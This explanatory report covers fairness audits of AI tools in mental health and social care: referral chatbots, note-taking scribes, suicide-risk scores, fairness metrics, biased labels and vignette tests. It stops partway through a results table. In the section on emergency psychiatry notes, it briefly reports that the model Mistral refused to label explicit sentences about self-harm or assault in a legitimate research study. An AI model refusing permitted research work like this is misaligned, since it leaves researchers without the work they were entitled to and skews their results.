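# Auditing AI Outputs for Fairness in Mental Health and Social Services

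## What these AI systems do and how fairness is measured

A fairness audit tests whether an AI system serves some groups of people worse than others, judged against a standard the auditor states in advance. In mental health and social services, these people are clients, such as someone asking for therapy, an older person whose care needs the council is assessing, or a veteran at risk of suicide. The groups are mostly defined by characteristics named in discrimination law, such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected attributes. A disparity is a measured difference between groups. It is not necessarily unjustified, because the groups may differ in what they need.

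### Four uses

In England, adults with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the public health service's programme of psychological treatment. About 40% of its services use the chatbot Limbic Access, according to *Information about the technologies*, part of an evaluation by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to adopt. The chatbot asks about symptoms, collects scores from standard questionnaires and writes a report for the clinician, with a risk level and a set of "diagnosis predictors". The clinician reads the report, assesses the person, and decides what the problem is and how to treat it. Limbic Access can also suggest a label for the problem, but NICE left that function out of its evaluation because, under the programme's manual, such labels require a full assessment led by a clinician.

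Social workers have taken up AI mainly for writing. An AI scribe records and transcribes a conversation, then drafts the case note using a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Magic Notes, which more than 40 English local authorities have piloted. The tool turns the recording of a needs assessment into a summary that fits the council's template. The social worker reads the summary, ideally corrects it, and uses it to decide what care the person needs.

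Chatbot replies go directly to the client, without a professional checking them first. According to NICE, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, which is used in several NHS Talking Therapies services, collects referral details, immediately directs people elsewhere if they fall outside the age or area limits, and offers mindfulness exercises during the process. A professional later reviews the cases it flags, but after reading a reply, the client decides whether to continue, try another service, or give up.

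A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely an outcome is for one client. REACH VET, a programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, scores patients for suicide risk. Each month the software scans their health records and flags the 0.1% at highest risk, according to the news report *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* describes how a coordinator at the medical centre then reads the list on a dashboard and passes the names to clinicians, who reassess each veteran's treatment and contact the veteran.

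### Output, decision and effect

An auditor can test the system's output, the decision a worker makes using it, or the effect on the client. Ragnedda and Ruiu observe in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) that most technical audits focus on the system itself, checking whether it performs consistently, whether error rates differ between groups, and whether the documented controls work. A system can pass all these checks and still predict the wrong thing, such as past spending on a patient instead of the patient's need.

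A social worker may catch a bad AI summary or approve it. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reports on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, with social workers and officials in 17 local authorities. Some of the social workers spent a few minutes checking a transcript and others spent hours. They had caught errors as serious as false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias in the summaries might be harder for them to spot. That seems right, since the notes as a whole can be biased even if no single note looks wrong.

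Carers put a lot of weight on this check. Meers and colleagues gave 1,102 carers in England one of three versions of the same needs assessment and asked whether the process had produced enough information for a fair decision. When the social worker took notes by hand, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 39 percentage points. When the social worker reviewed an AI summary, the margin was 43 points. When nobody checked the summary, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 14 points. These are opinions about an invented case, and they don't measure how often a review catches an error. The evidence on clinicians is even more limited. NICE's *Committee discussion* calls the effect of referral chatbots on clinical decisions unclear, and records its experts' concern that the software might present information selectively and so lead a clinician towards the wrong diagnosis.

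Sometimes a model's output leads to no decision. In March 2017, soon after REACH VET began, clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of the veterans on the model's list and tried to contact 43%, according to slides from ISCTM (2021), a scientific society for clinical trials. By September 2021, both figures had reached 99%. An audit of the model in spring 2017 could have found the list fair even though clinicians had made no attempt to contact 57% of the veterans on it.

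Effects on clients are the hardest to measure, but they are the reason for measuring everything else. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, a team from the company that makes the chatbot Limbic Access, followed 129,400 patients across 28 Talking Therapies services and credited the chatbot with a 15% increase in total referrals. NICE accepted that referrals from ethnic minorities and from people with diverse gender identities had gone up, but noted a lack of evidence about people who could not get into the service or were sent elsewhere. A referral is also only the start of treatment, and evidence on outcomes is scarce. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* states that no large-scale deployment of AI mental health tools has been systematically evaluated for its effects on equity.

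### Fairness and inclusivity

Auditors use "fairness" to mean that clients in each group get output of the same quality, or with the same rate of error. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for LLMs in mental health, treats fairness as equal quality of service and compares replies on fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. Inclusivity is a separate question of whether the system works at all for people whose language, culture, disability or identity its makers may not have expected.

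The NICE committee heard that a chatbot may misread someone who speaks English as an additional language, and that a translation may not fit the person's culture. It also heard that people with severe physical disabilities may need adaptive technology that the referral software does not support, and that people who live with domestic violence may avoid a digital form because they worry about confidentiality. For AI scribes, Meers and colleagues cite earlier trials in which speech recognition was less accurate for certain accents, dialects and speech disorders.

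A system can do well on fairness and badly on inclusivity. Suppose a referral chatbot makes equally few mistakes for men and women, and for Black and white clients, among everyone who finishes the questions, but people with little English give up halfway. An auditor who calculates error rates from completed records will miss them. Tests with artificial prompts have a similar gap. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) first checks whether a model refuses to help people of a given age, gender or nationality, then compares the tone of the answers it does give. But the test adds those identities to otherwise identical prompts, so it leaves out people whose way of writing the model misunderstands.

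Inclusivity also depends on the service around the tool. NICE's committee thought people were unlikely to lose out from referral chatbots if services kept other ways to access them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that older adults, people on low incomes and ethnic minorities tend to trust and use digital tools less, so these groups could lose out where such a tool replaces a person.

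### The measures

In the formulas below, P(x | y) means the share of people with y who also have x. A client is "in need" if they have the condition or outcome the tool should detect, and "flagged" if the tool picks them out.

Statistical parity holds when each group receives the output at the same rate:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The formula does not include need, which is convenient when nobody has recorded who was in need but a drawback when the groups differ in need. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) finds the measure well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

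Equal opportunity looks only at the clients in need and compares the share of them that the tool flags, which is its sensitivity:

P(flagged | in need, group A) = P(flagged | in need, group B)

The term "equal opportunity" comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) applied both statistical parity and equal opportunity to predictions of where 471 homeless clients would end up living. It used versions of both measures that allow for four possible outcomes instead of two.

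The false positive rate covers the other half of the caseload, the people who did not need flagging:

False positive rate = P(flagged | not in need)

An auditor calculates the tool's sensitivity for each group and compares the results. Equalized odds is a stricter standard that requires both sensitivity and the false positive rate to match across groups.

Calibration turns the question round. It starts from the score and asks how often people with that score turn out to be in need:

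P(in need | score s, group A) = P(in need | score s, group B), for every score s

If this holds, a clinician who sees a score of 7 can read it the same way whoever the client is.

Counterfactual fairness is about one person at a time. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

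P(output if this client were in group A | the client's record) = P(output if this client were in group B | the client's record)

In Kusner and colleagues' definition, changing a person's group also changes everything that group membership causes, but leaves everything else the same. In their example, an insurer charges more for red cars. If one racial group prefers red cars but has no more accidents than anyone else, its members pay more on average despite posing no greater risk, even though the insurer never looked at race. Testing for this properly requires a model of what causes what, and it is hard to see how anyone would build one for a psychiatric history.

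Auditors of LLMs therefore settle for a simpler procedure called the counterfactual test, in which they run the same case twice, changing only the client's identity, and compare the outputs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in real care records but had to leave out those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because the swapped version would no longer describe a comparable situation. Comparing the outputs is also difficult when they are text, because paragraphs can't be subtracted from each other as risk scores can. Rickman scored the summaries with two ready-made measures of how positive a text is, and the two correlated at only 0.09.

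### One tool, two groups

Even a good tool usually can't meet all of these measures at once, as a small example shows. Groups A and B have 1,000 clients each. 200 people in group A and 100 in group B are in need, so the groups' base rates (the shares of people in need) are 20% and 10%. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people in need, and half of the people it flags are in need.

| | Group A | Group B |
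|---|---|---|
| In need | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Flagged and in need | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged but not in need | 160 | 80 |
| In need but missed | 40 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged clients in need | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 800 = 20% | 80 of 900 = 8.9% |

The tool meets equal opportunity, and flagged clients are equally likely to need help in both groups. But among clients who don't need help, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The tool also fails statistical parity, since it flags 32% of group A and 16% of group B.

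None of this comes from a fault in the tool. False positives are the flagged clients who are not in need, so their number follows from how many the tool flags correctly and from how reliable a flag is. Divide by everyone not in need and the result is an identity that Chouldechova set out:

False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

Precision here is the share of flagged clients who are in need, also called the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.8 = 8.9% for group B. Because the second and third terms are the same for both groups and the first depends only on the base rate, the false positive rates must differ if the base rates do.

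Requiring equal false positive rates would make the tool worse in other ways. If precision stayed at one half, lowering group A's rate to 8.9% would mean finding only 71 of the 200 people in need, instead of the current 160. A stricter cut-off would normally raise precision, so the real loss would be smaller. Raising group B's rate to 20% instead would flag 180 people in that group who are not in need, and fewer than a third of the group's flags would be correct. Separate cut-offs for each group can equalize the error rates, as a worked case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows, but then two clients with the same score are treated differently because of their group.

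The identity came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. ProPublica journalists showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both findings were correct, and they occur together when base rates differ as much as they did in Chouldechova's data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

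Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader version for scores. A score can be calibrated and also have equal group averages, both among people in need and among people not in need, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The theorem also covers human judgement, so a service that goes back from software to caseworkers faces the same conflict. The theorem cannot establish whether the base rates are accurate. They come from records, which may cover need more completely in one group than in another.

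### When a flag brings help and when it brings an investigation

Which fairness measure should take priority depends on what happens to a person after the flag. If a flag in the earlier example leads to an offer of help, the serious mistake is to miss someone who needs it, and the tool misses one in five in both groups. A needless offer does the client little harm. But if the flag opens an investigation, as a child-welfare score can, the same tool is hard to defend, because among people with nothing to find, 160 in group A come under suspicion, compared with 80 in group B.

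*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) builds this question into an audit toolkit for public services. Users of its "fairness tree" decide early on whether an intervention helps or hurts people. The tree then directs them to metrics based on missed clients for helpful interventions and false alarms for harmful ones. The distinction can be narrow in housing, where a risk score might be used to send a family either assistance or an inspection that ends in fines. Users can also set a tolerance, such as requiring every group's rate to be between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. In the example, sensitivity passes easily, but the false positive rate fails because it is 2.25 times the other group's.

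Scarce places complicate the choice of measure, because sensitivity is of little use when almost everyone in need goes unflagged whatever the model does. One of the toolkit's test cases was a US city that could offer preventive help to only 150 of about 400,000 people who had been through its criminal justice system repeatedly. Saleiro and colleagues instead measured the share of unflagged people who were in need, which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. The city's existing rule, based on how often someone had recently come into contact with the system, was more biased on this measure than the model. In the two-group example, the same calculation gives 5.9% for group A and 2.4% for group B, so even a tool with equal sensitivity leaves more unmet need in the group that had more need to begin with.

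REACH VET has the same difficulty because it flags one patient in a thousand. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of deaths by suicide overall and 82.4% among veterans involved with the criminal courts, a group with one of the highest suicide rates. Its sensitivity was therefore much higher for that group, at about 18% compared with 2% overall. A summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports "equitable performance across demographic groups" for the updated model, REACH VET 2.0. That claim needs to specify a measure, because a model can be equally sensitive across groups without being equally well calibrated.

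The case for calibration is strongest when a clinician reads the score itself and applies one cut-off to everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends it for that use, but prefers equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that triggers a second look and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. It also points out that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any two races, so the conflict is not confined to race. The worked example gives the objection to this measure some support, because group A's higher false positive rate resulted from its base rate alone. But the people wrongly investigated bear the burden whatever its cause, and an audit that omitted the rate would hide that burden from whoever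 decides whether the tool is worth using.

Auditors have several kinds of evidence to draw on, and each answers a fairly narrow question.

| Audit evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual test on vignettes (short invented cases) | Does the suggested diagnosis or treatment change when only the client's identity changes? |
| Counterfactual test on notes and case records | Does the summary describe the same needs differently for different clients? |
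| Ratings of chatbot replies | Do people in distress get equally good and safe answers whoever they are? |
| Errors compared with recorded outcomes | Does the tool miss, or wrongly flag, more people in one group? |
| Study of a tool in use | Do workers' decisions differ between groups once they have the tool? |
| Data on access and recovery | Who gets into the service, who drops out, and who gets better? |

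## How gaps in data produce unequal outputs

A model that scores clients or suggests diagnoses learns from the records of earlier clients. Each training case pairs an input, such as what a person wrote, with a label, the recorded answer the model learns to predict. Training adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible across all the cases together, which does not ensure that it matches them equally well for every group.

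Data can lead to unequal outputs in four ways. It may include too few people from a group, or people in that group may express the same distress differently from other people. The labels may repeat clinicians' past misjudgements, or they may measure something other than what the service wants to know. A system can have several of these faults at once, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

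### Too few examples

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect depression from what 1,000 people write about how they feel. Of these people, 900 are in group A and 100 are in group B. Some people in both groups use a phrase about aches and tiredness, which, for simplicity, is the model's only clue.

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Use the phrase | 90 | 20 | 110 |
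| Use the phrase and are depressed | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Risk among people who use the phrase | 10% | 70% | 21% |

The model doesn't take group into account, so it learns the pooled rate of 21%. If it flags people whose estimated risk is at least 50%, it flags nobody who uses the phrase and misses all 14 depressed people in group B who used it. It also misses 9 depressed people in group A, but flagging them would have meant flagging 81 others who aren't depressed.

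The developer could easily overlook this because it lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Of the 110 people who use the phrase, the blind model classifies 87 correctly. A model that could distinguish the groups would flag only the 20 in group B and classify 95 correctly, a gain of 8 people in 1,000.

Training a separate model for group B would bring another difficulty, because 20 people are too few to estimate the risk precisely. With 14 depressed out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so the developer can't be sure that the phrase should trigger a flag. More data reliably reduces this kind of error. With 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

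Research on detecting depression from language draws on a narrow range of people. The review *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* found that most studies took place in high-income countries, primarily the United States. A model can do well on the people it was trained on and poorly on others, as *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* found for a model that analyses patients' voices. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person without depression, where 0.5 is chance. The team's earlier study at a single site had reached 0.93. Across sites, the AUC was 0.63, and the model flagged 95% of the depressed patients but also 68% of the others. Removing the influence of age and education lowered the AUC to 0.59, which suggests that the model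 relied partly on these traits. The test included only 39 patients, so these figures are rough. Models can also perform poorly for women when their final training uses a mostly male sample, and speech recognisers can perform poorly for speakers whose accents were rare in the training data.

Leaving a group out of research can also distort the questionnaires that supply the labels. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, Alison Darcy, whose team developed the therapy chatbot Woebot, describes eating disorder questionnaires that researchers had developed with mostly female participants. Boys with anorexia often didn't report the fear of weight gain that the questionnaires asked about, so they could go undiagnosed. Even if a developer collected thousands more boys' scores on such a questionnaire, the labels would still miss these boys.

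### The same distress in different words

Group B in the example is small, but the phrase also means something different there. Suppose the developer recruits until group B also has 900 people, with the same habits of speech. Of the 180 who use the phrase, 126 are depressed. The pooled risk becomes 135 out of 270, or 50%, and the model starts to flag everyone who uses the phrase. It finds all 126 depressed people in group B who use it, but wrongly flags 81 people in group A. The 50% estimate is wrong for both groups, since the true risks are still 10% in group A and 70% in group B. The extra data has moved much of the harm from group B to group A, and the model still needs a way to tell which meaning applies.

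That assumes the text contains the signal, but in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) found a case where it may not. They recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half white, with the two groups matched on age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire.

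Earlier research had found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. In this sample, more severe depression went with more frequent use of these words among white participants but not among Black participants, although Black participants used them more overall and varied about as much in how often they used them. The team also identified 23 clusters of negative words that were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of these clusters, including self-criticism and worthlessness, were associated with depression only among white participants.

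Rai and colleagues then trained one model on white users' posts and another on a similar amount of Black users' posts, and tested each on both groups. The figures below are correlations between predicted and reported severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

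Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in severity when the model was trained and tested on white users' posts, but under 2% for Black users whichever model was used. Even the model trained on Black users' posts did better on white users than on Black users, which suggests that the shortage of Black people in earlier datasets was not the only problem. A second type of model, built on the language model BERT, showed the same pattern.

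The cause is still unclear. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it shows in features they didn't measure, such as tone or speed of speech. Rai told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, that models might need more data to learn the patterns, or that stigma might keep signs of depression off social media. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, also discusses the social media setting. Facebook posts are public and short, and people who expect prejudice have good reason to keep their distress for private conversations. De Freitas also argues that newer language models might interpret Black users' writing better because they are trained on far more varied text than the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT.

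The objection about setting is reasonable, and the same failure may not occur in a therapy chatbot, where people write privately and at length. The argument about newer models is a prediction that De Freitas doesn't test. The same letter reports that many mental health apps respond less appropriately to vague statements of distress than to explicit ones, which could disadvantage any group whose members tend to express distress indirectly.

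Later research has found related errors in emotion detection. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models on 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area, some of which contained features of African American Vernacular English. On tweets with those features, the models reported anger and disgust too often and recognised joy poorly. They also predicted more anger and disgust as profanity increased, which suggests that they misclassified casual swearing as hostility. Annotators who weren't African American also saw too much disgust in these tweets, so training a model on more of their labels would have reproduced the error.

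Vocal signs of depression may also differ between languages. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites evidence that slower speech is associated with more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. Pitch variation is another common marker, but pitch distinguishes words in tonal languages, so speakers have less freedom to vary it with mood. A model that relies on pitch is likely to miss depression in these speakers, and training it on more English recordings won't help.

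### Records that carry past judgements

In psychiatry, the label a model learns from is often a clinician's diagnosis. Suppose an emergency department sees 100 people from each of two groups, and 10 in each group have schizophrenia. Clinicians correctly diagnose all 20, but they also diagnose schizophrenia in 10 people in group B who don't have it. A model that reproduces these diagnoses exactly will show no errors in either group when tested against the records. Its real false positive rate is zero in group A and 10 out of 90, or 11%, in group B. An auditor who has only the records can't detect this error, and more records from the same department would repeat it.

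AI training data drawn from American psychiatry may carry biased diagnoses. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives the overdiagnosis of conduct disorders in young people of colour as an example. Schizophrenia is the most studied case. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the rate of diagnosis two to four times higher in Black patients than in white patients. Some researchers attribute part of the gap to depression, bipolar disorder or trauma being misdiagnosed as schizophrenia.

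Valentine and colleagues examined whether the way clinicians write about patients is connected to this gap. They took the first emergency psychiatric note for each of 29,005 patients at a large US medical centre between 2012 and 2023. Of these, 8,114 had a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis, and the rest had a diagnosis of anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. Black patients made up 41% of the schizophrenia group and 29% of the others.

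The researchers used an LLM, Mistral, to label each sentence negative, neutral or positive from the patient's perspective. Negative sentences included those that doubted a patient's credibility or presented the patient as uncooperative or threatening. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 90 sentences. They agreed with 78% of Mistral's negative labels, and Mistral had identified 70% of the sentences they considered negative. It did worse on the other labels, so the researchers used only the share of sentences in each note that it labelled negative.

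That share averaged 28% for patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis and 22% for the others. After the team adjusted for age, sex, race, neighbourhood income and history of trauma or substance use, it was the strongest predictor of the diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 1.34. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome between groups, or between higher and lower values of a measure, and 1 means no difference.) Black patients had higher odds of the diagnosis than white patients (odds ratio 1.10) when the analysis left out the measure of negative language, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team included it.

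The link with race is less direct than this suggests. Black patients had among the fewest negative sentences, averaging 6.6 against 7.1 for Asian patients. But clinicians also wrote less about them, 27 sentences against 30, so a slightly higher share of the sentences was negative. A high negative share also raised the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis more for Black patients than for white patients. Some of the racial gap therefore remained among the patients whom clinicians had described most negatively.

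Severity is a plausible alternative explanation for much of the association, because schizophrenia can produce behaviour that anyone writing an honest note would describe in negative terms. Valentine and colleagues reply that Mistral refused to label the most explicit sentences, such as those about self-harm or assault, so the measure may have excluded the worst symptoms. This reply isn't very convincing, because fewer than 1% of sentences went unlabelled at first and the team reran the refused ones.

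The study examined notes but didn't train a diagnostic tool on them. A developer who did would be using a disputed diagnosis as the label and giving the model the clinician's tone as a clue to it. Deleting the patient's race from the record would leave both problems in place. An independent diagnosis would help more, for example from clinicians who reassess a sample of patients without seeing the original notes.

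### A label that measures the wrong thing

Even accurate records can mislead when they use a proxy label, one that stands in for something else. The best-known example comes from general medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

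The team had the scores and health records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for the programme. For the rest of the top 45%, each patient's own doctor considered whether the programme would help.

The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but insurance data doesn't record need. The manufacturer therefore trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs, without using race as an input. The score was well calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the score was badly biased against Black patients as a prediction of illness. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

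The difference arose because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulties with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, even an accurate forecast of spending would understate Black patients' needs.

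To measure the disparity, the team ran a simulation. Wherever a white patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase comes from the simulation, not from a retrained model, and the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which a real model can't know in advance.

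In a separate experiment, the team retrained models using the same patients and inputs and changed only the label. The table shows which patients scored in the top 3%.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
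| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, which then accounted for more of the chronic illness and less of the spending. An insurer mainly trying to control total costs might still prefer the first row. The count of conditions is also an imperfect label because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the count will understate their illness too.

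Doctors' review corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the people with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. In the same data, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to build the change into a later version. The paper doesn't report how many more Black patients received help.

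Proxy labels are also used in social services. For example, a child-welfare score trained to predict removal into foster care reflects agencies' decisions as well as what happens to children.

### Plausible patients in a wrong population

More data reduces errors that come from chance, so it helps a group with few cases. It can't correct a faulty label, because every new case has the same fault. The added cases also have to come from the group that lacks them, and a sample that mirrors the population won't supply many. A group that makes up 5% of the population contributes only 50 people to a study of 1,000. Darcy's team at Woebot therefore recruited extra people from such groups to compare results between them.

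Recruiting patients is slow, but LLMs can generate simulated patients in any quantity. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) tested whether simulated patients resemble real ones. Each prompt described one person by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and asked the model to fill in mental health questionnaires according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms for such a person. Keough worded each of 120 descriptions in two ways and ran each version 30 times on each of four models, producing 28,800 responses. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) were inexpensive ones that a large simulation project might have used in early 2026.

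Keough compared the answers on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, with those of adults in NHANES, a US national health survey. The figures below exclude transgender patients, for whom the survey has no comparison data.

| | Simulated patients | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 to 4 | 26.5% | 77.1% |
| Score of 5 to 9 | 55.3% | 15.4% |
| Score of 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression | 18.2% | 7.5% |
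| Score of 20 or more | none of 14,400 | 0.6% |
| Black average minus white average | −0.13 points | +0.33 points |

Average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check, yet the individual patients looked plausible. Keough found that 97.3% of the responses scoring 10 or more passed a diagnostic rule, which requires a marked score for either low mood or loss of interest. Randomly recombined answers would have failed about four times as often.

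A clinician who reads one simulated patient's record can check whether the symptoms fit together, but can't tell from it how common such patients are. A file in which more than half the people score between 5 and 9 is not believable, even though any one person with a score of 7 is. The only way to detect this problem is to count the scores across the whole file and compare them with those of a real population.

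The size of the error is uncertain. Survey staff interviewed most of the real participants, and people report fewer symptoms face to face than in writing. The gaps shrank by roughly one point, but none closed, when the comparison used a more recent survey round in which people answered on a computer. Each prompt also described a single typical person, so the lack of severe cases partly reflects the design. Keough makes no claim about how much scores should vary. The raised averages and the missing racial gap are stronger evidence.

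For a fairness audit, the racial gap matters most. An auditor who used these patients as a reference population would find almost no difference in depression between Black and white people, and could mistake this product of the generator for a fact about people. Subtracting a fixed amount for each group wouldn't fix the data, because the gap varied by model. Black patients were about 0.2 points above white patients in two models, and 0.4 and 0.6 points below in the other two. Repeating the same prompt moved about a third of patients into a different severity category.

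The simulated transgender patients scored about three points higher than the cisgender ones, and nobody can check that figure against a national survey. The 2022 US National Health Interview Survey included questions on both depression and gender identity, but the statistics agency left the answers to the gender identity questions out of its public data, and the survey dropped those questions in 2025.

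## Experiments that change only the client's identity in invented psychiatric cases

An auditor can use invented patients in a counterfactual test, which changes only the client's identity, even though Keough found that simulated patients represent a population poorly. Both versions of the case describe the same symptoms, so the auditor doesn't need to know how common such cases are or which diagnosis is right.

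### From vignette to odds ratio

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to anorexia, which clinicians have often missed in men, ethnic minorities and people on low incomes.

The team first wrote vignettes, using ChatGPT and Claude for early drafts. Some described unmistakable anorexia, with a client who counts every calorie, has lost a lot of weight and still fears gaining any, despite medical warnings. Others were deliberately ambiguous, such as one in which the client has lost weight and withdrawn from other people after a stressful event but denies any preoccupation with food.

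Every vignette opened with a few sentences giving the client's gender, race, age group, income and fluency in English, and whether they lived in a city. These traits have 192 combinations (2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2). With three writing styles and two levels of clarity, that makes 1,152 vignettes. Within each style and level of clarity, the text after the opening was identical.

McCalla and colleagues sent every vignette to ten model configurations, a cheaper and a more advanced one from each of five families (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral), and collected 11,520 outputs. An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so many auditors repeat each prompt and average the results. The researchers ran each vignette only once per configuration, but kept the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, close to zero. As a check, they reran 192 vignettes on eight configurations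 at two slightly different temperatures, and the diagnoses agreed 97.5% of the time.

To make the answers countable, the prompt asked for only the single most likely diagnosis, and the team sorted the replies into anorexia, major depression, avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder and everything else. Such short answers are easy to compare across models, but they don't show how close the model was to choosing another diagnosis. If a model ranks depression barely ahead of anorexia, a small effect of the client's identity can change the answer.

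To separate the effects of the different traits, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which for depression has this form:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = baseline + LLM + race + gender + age + income + English + location

Here p is the probability of a depression diagnosis, and the regression estimates a number for each term on the right. The "LLM" term accounts for some models diagnosing depression more readily than others. Raising *e* to the number for "Black" gives the odds ratio for Black patients relative to White patients.

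The last step is to correct for differences that arise by chance. When a trait has no effect, a comparison still has a 5% chance of passing the usual threshold for statistical significance, so an auditor who makes 100 such comparisons can expect about five false alarms. McCalla and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of false alarms among the differences that pass. Some other auditors use the Holm correction, which is stricter and limits the chance of even one false alarm.

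### Reading an odds ratio of six

The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases they did so only 23.6% of the time, and the diagnosis depended heavily on the opening sentences.

| Patient's race in the vignette | Depression diagnosed | Odds ratio | Anorexia diagnosed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.8% | 1 (reference) | 25.4% | 1 (reference) |
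| Black | 62% | 6.09 | 15.6% | 0.51 |
| Latine | 71% | 9.57 | 7.4% | 0.20 |
| Asian | about 15% (implied by the overall rate) | 0.50 | 46.4% | 2.88 |

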